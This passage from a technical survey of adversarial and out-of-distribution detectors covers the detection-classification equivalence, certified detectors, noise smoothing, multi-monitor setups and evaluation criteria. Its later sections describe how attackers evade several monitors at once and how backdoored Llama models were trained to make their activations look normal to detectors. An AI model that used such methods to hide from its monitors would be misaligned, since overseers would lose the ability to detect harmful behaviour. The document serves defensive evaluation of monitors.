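
1. Run the detector on the input. If the detector accepts the input, use its label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, search within ε/2 for another input that it accepts, and use that input's label. If there is none, guess.

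To see why this works, take an original x on which the detector is robust, and an altered version x̂ at most ε/2 away. The search will find something, because x itself is within reach and the detector accepts it. Any accepted input x′ that the search finds satisfies

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector is robust up to ε around x, so its label for x′ must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

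The search in step 2 is intractable for a deep network, so the theorem does not provide a practical classifier, but the construction needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that data seems to limit robust classifiers more than computing power does, so even a slow classifier would be surprising if it were more robust than any existing one. This argument is a judgment about current methods and is not part of the proof.

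A converse theorem shows that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε, though the detector may reject some unaltered inputs. Detection can therefore cover about twice the distance that classification can. Both proofs require a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of an adversarial sticker's size does not. The proofs also don't apply to new content that isn't an altered version of a familiar input.

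### Checking published claims

Tramèr compared 14 published detectors with the best known classifiers, using input changes half as large for the classifiers. For 12 of the detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. For example, the results for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector implied at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when every pixel value could change by 20 steps out of 255, while the best classifier reached 59% at 10 steps. More likely, the tests were too weak, since most of the papers had used only fixed attacks.

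An evaluator can make the same comparison from a few published numbers:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + miss rate + classifier's ordinary error rate)

For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies robust accuracy of at least 56% at a Euclidean distance of 4. The best classifier known at a distance of 2 had 10% robust accuracy.

Results backed by proofs fit the theorem much better. One classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255, and one detector had 37% at 8/255.

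### Certified detection of altered images

A certificate is a proof that a property holds for every input within a stated distance of the original, including any an opponent might choose. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) certifies that a detector will catch every alteration within that distance that changes the classifier's answer.

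Their detector uses the margin q, the gap between the highest class score and the second highest, instead of intermediate activations. The margin is zero where the classifier's answer changes. If the scores cannot change quickly, a small alteration cannot take an image far past that point. A network has a Lipschitz constant L if its outputs never change by more than L times the change in its input. An image that changed class within a Euclidean distance ε must then have

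q ≤ √2 · L · ε

The detector flags every image with a margin this small. On a CIFAR-10 network designed to have L = 1, it caught 100% of the successful alterations, but it also flagged many ordinary images:

| Certified distance ε | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% |

These distances are small. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.5% of its range already gives a distance of 0.3.

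Ordinary networks usually have no useful known value of L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one near each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, this version caught every altered image in the main tests, but the proof covered only 62% to 83% of them. Whether the proof covers a given image depends on the unaltered original, which a developer doesn't have for a live input. The false positive rate rose from about 15% at a distance of 0.05 to 93% at 0.5. Training the classifier on adversarial examples reduced one false positive rate from 93.6% to 32.2%. The researchers make no claim beyond the stated distance.

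### Certified out-of-distribution detection

Other certificates cover images that are unfamiliar to begin with. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained classifiers to have provably low confidence on an unfamiliar image and on every slightly altered version of it. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) found that this approach lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 87%, compared with 95% for their newer method.

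The newer method adds a small second network that estimates the probability p_in that an image is familiar. With K classes, the final probability of class y is

p(y|x) = p_in(x) · p_class(y|x) + (1 − p_in(x)) / K

A low p_in limits the final confidence even if the main classifier assigns one class a probability of 1. For example, if p_in is provably at most 0.2 and there are nine classes, the confidence cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.8/9 ≈ 0.29. To prove a limit on p_in, the researchers calculate the highest and lowest values that each number in the second network could take if every pixel changed by up to 1% of its range.

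The test used a classifier of nine animal groups, with photos of flowers, aircraft and cars as the unfamiliar images. The AUROC was 0.969 to 0.999 on unaltered photos, and the guaranteed AUROC was 0.575 to 0.674. A similar classifier without the second network did about as well on unaltered photos, but its AUROC fell below 0.02 under attack.

The method needs suitable unfamiliar images for training, and its guarantee does not cover alterations to familiar images. Meinke and colleagues also found that no existing method could guarantee a useful miss rate with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) offers guarantees against alterations within a certified Euclidean distance of the original image, for any network architecture and without additional training.

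A detector can stay within its certified limits and still miss almost all outliers. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies a detector that updates its own reference data and has certified limits on false positives and on contamination of those data. When the researchers made the outliers resemble normal inputs more closely, both limits held, but recall fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

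### Averaging over noisy copies

Some defenses improve robustness without formally guaranteeing it. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes one that adds random noise to 25 copies of an image, takes the median of their scores and favors images whose scores vary little. When an attacker could change each pixel value in unfamiliar images by up to 8 steps out of 255, this defense raised a feature-based detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.179 to 0.588. The detector still missed 82% of those images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

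More noise helps against attacks up to a point but makes ordinary detection worse. The next table gives AUROCs for a version that uses the classifier's output probabilities, under the same limit on alterations.

| Noise level | Unaltered images | Unfamiliar images altered to look familiar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.505 |

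Stoica and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the complete defense. These worked slightly less well than attacks on the underlying score, but that test used only five noisy copies and half the permitted change.

### Several layers and independent monitors

Combining monitors on different layers can help detect natural shifts, but an attacker may be able to evade several monitors at once. If two monitors each miss 10% of bad inputs independently, together they miss 1%, and an attacker will look for inputs in that 1%. Tramèr's theorem also applies to the combination, because a system that rejects any input flagged by at least one monitor is itself a detector. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, an attack that accounted for two layers evaded every Mahalanobis-type detector tested.

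*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a Mahalanobis detector that combines measurements from several layers, built after an activation-based jailbreak defense failed a new evaluation. The detector treats both harmless requests and plainly worded harmful ones as normal, so it detects signs of manipulation and leaves harmful topics to other safeguards. It clearly separated the study's new adversarial prompts from ordinary ones and worked on several types of jailbreak. However, the new prompts were made to defeat the old defense, so success on them is weak evidence that the detector would catch prompts made to evade it.

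It should be harder for an input to evade several monitors that use different evidence than to evade monitors on several layers of one network. An input that produces normal activations may still lead to a harmful reply that a separate model can read, or to an action that appears in a log.

### Detectors for planted triggers

An attacker who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor. In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) tested four unsupervised detectors on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B models with known trigger words. One uses Mahalanobis distance, and the other three measure how well a model of normal data can rebuild an activation or a pattern of attention between tokens. The combined system, Safety-Net, raises an alarm if any of the four does.

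The researchers also trained the models to make their internal states look normal when the trigger was present. The table shows results for Llama-3's activations before and after this training.

| Detector | Harmful cases caught, before | Harmful cases caught, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 4% | 11% | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder | 100% | 17% | 0.76 | 0.41 |
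| Variational autoencoder | 92% | 17% | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Any of the four | 100% | 100% | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Two detectors failed, but Mahalanobis distance did not, so the combined system still caught every case. Across all the tests, it caught between 96% and 100% of harmful cases. The paper calls this figure accuracy, but a system that flagged every input would also score 100%. The combined AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.87, which suggests that catching this many harmful cases would also mean flagging many harmless inputs.

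The results assume a clean reference set. Chaudhary and Barez also knew the triggers and used them to choose which layers to examine. They designed the evasion tests themselves, and they acknowledge that more sophisticated deception might evade detection. Fixed trigger words may be an easy case. In Keenan and colleagues' backdoor tests, Mahalanobis distance did far better when the trigger was a fixed tag than when it was a fact about the user.

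### What to require of a robustness claim

Before accepting that a detector is robust, an evaluator should ask for the following:

1. **A defined opponent.** The claim should state what the opponent can change and by how much, what they know about the detector, and how many attempts they get. A limit on pixel changes says nothing about rewording a request.
2. **An adaptive test by independent people.** The testers should know how the whole system works, including any second check, and have time to revise their approach after a failure.
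3. **Evidence that the test was strong enough.** Detection should break down when the permitted changes are large enough. One detector in Tramèr's survey reportedly missed at most 5% of altered digits at a distance much larger than the average gap between a digit and the nearest one of another class. An adequate attack would have reduced it to chance.
4. **Joint results for detection and behavior.** An input that avoids an alarm but no longer causes the harmful behavior is not a successful evasion. The test should report how often both happen together.
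5. **Recall at the threshold in use.** The false positive rate should come from realistic harmless inputs, including compressed images, typos and unfamiliar languages.
6. **A comparison with robust classifiers.** For small alterations to images, compare the claim with the best classifier at half the distance. A large gap calls for a much stronger test or a proof.
7. **The exact terms of any certificate.** These include which error it limits, which inputs and distances it covers, what it assumes, and how many ordinary inputs the detector flags under those terms.
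8. **Access for retesting.** Outside researchers need the code and the detector, and the developers should repeat the adaptive test whenever they change the model, the detector or the threshold.
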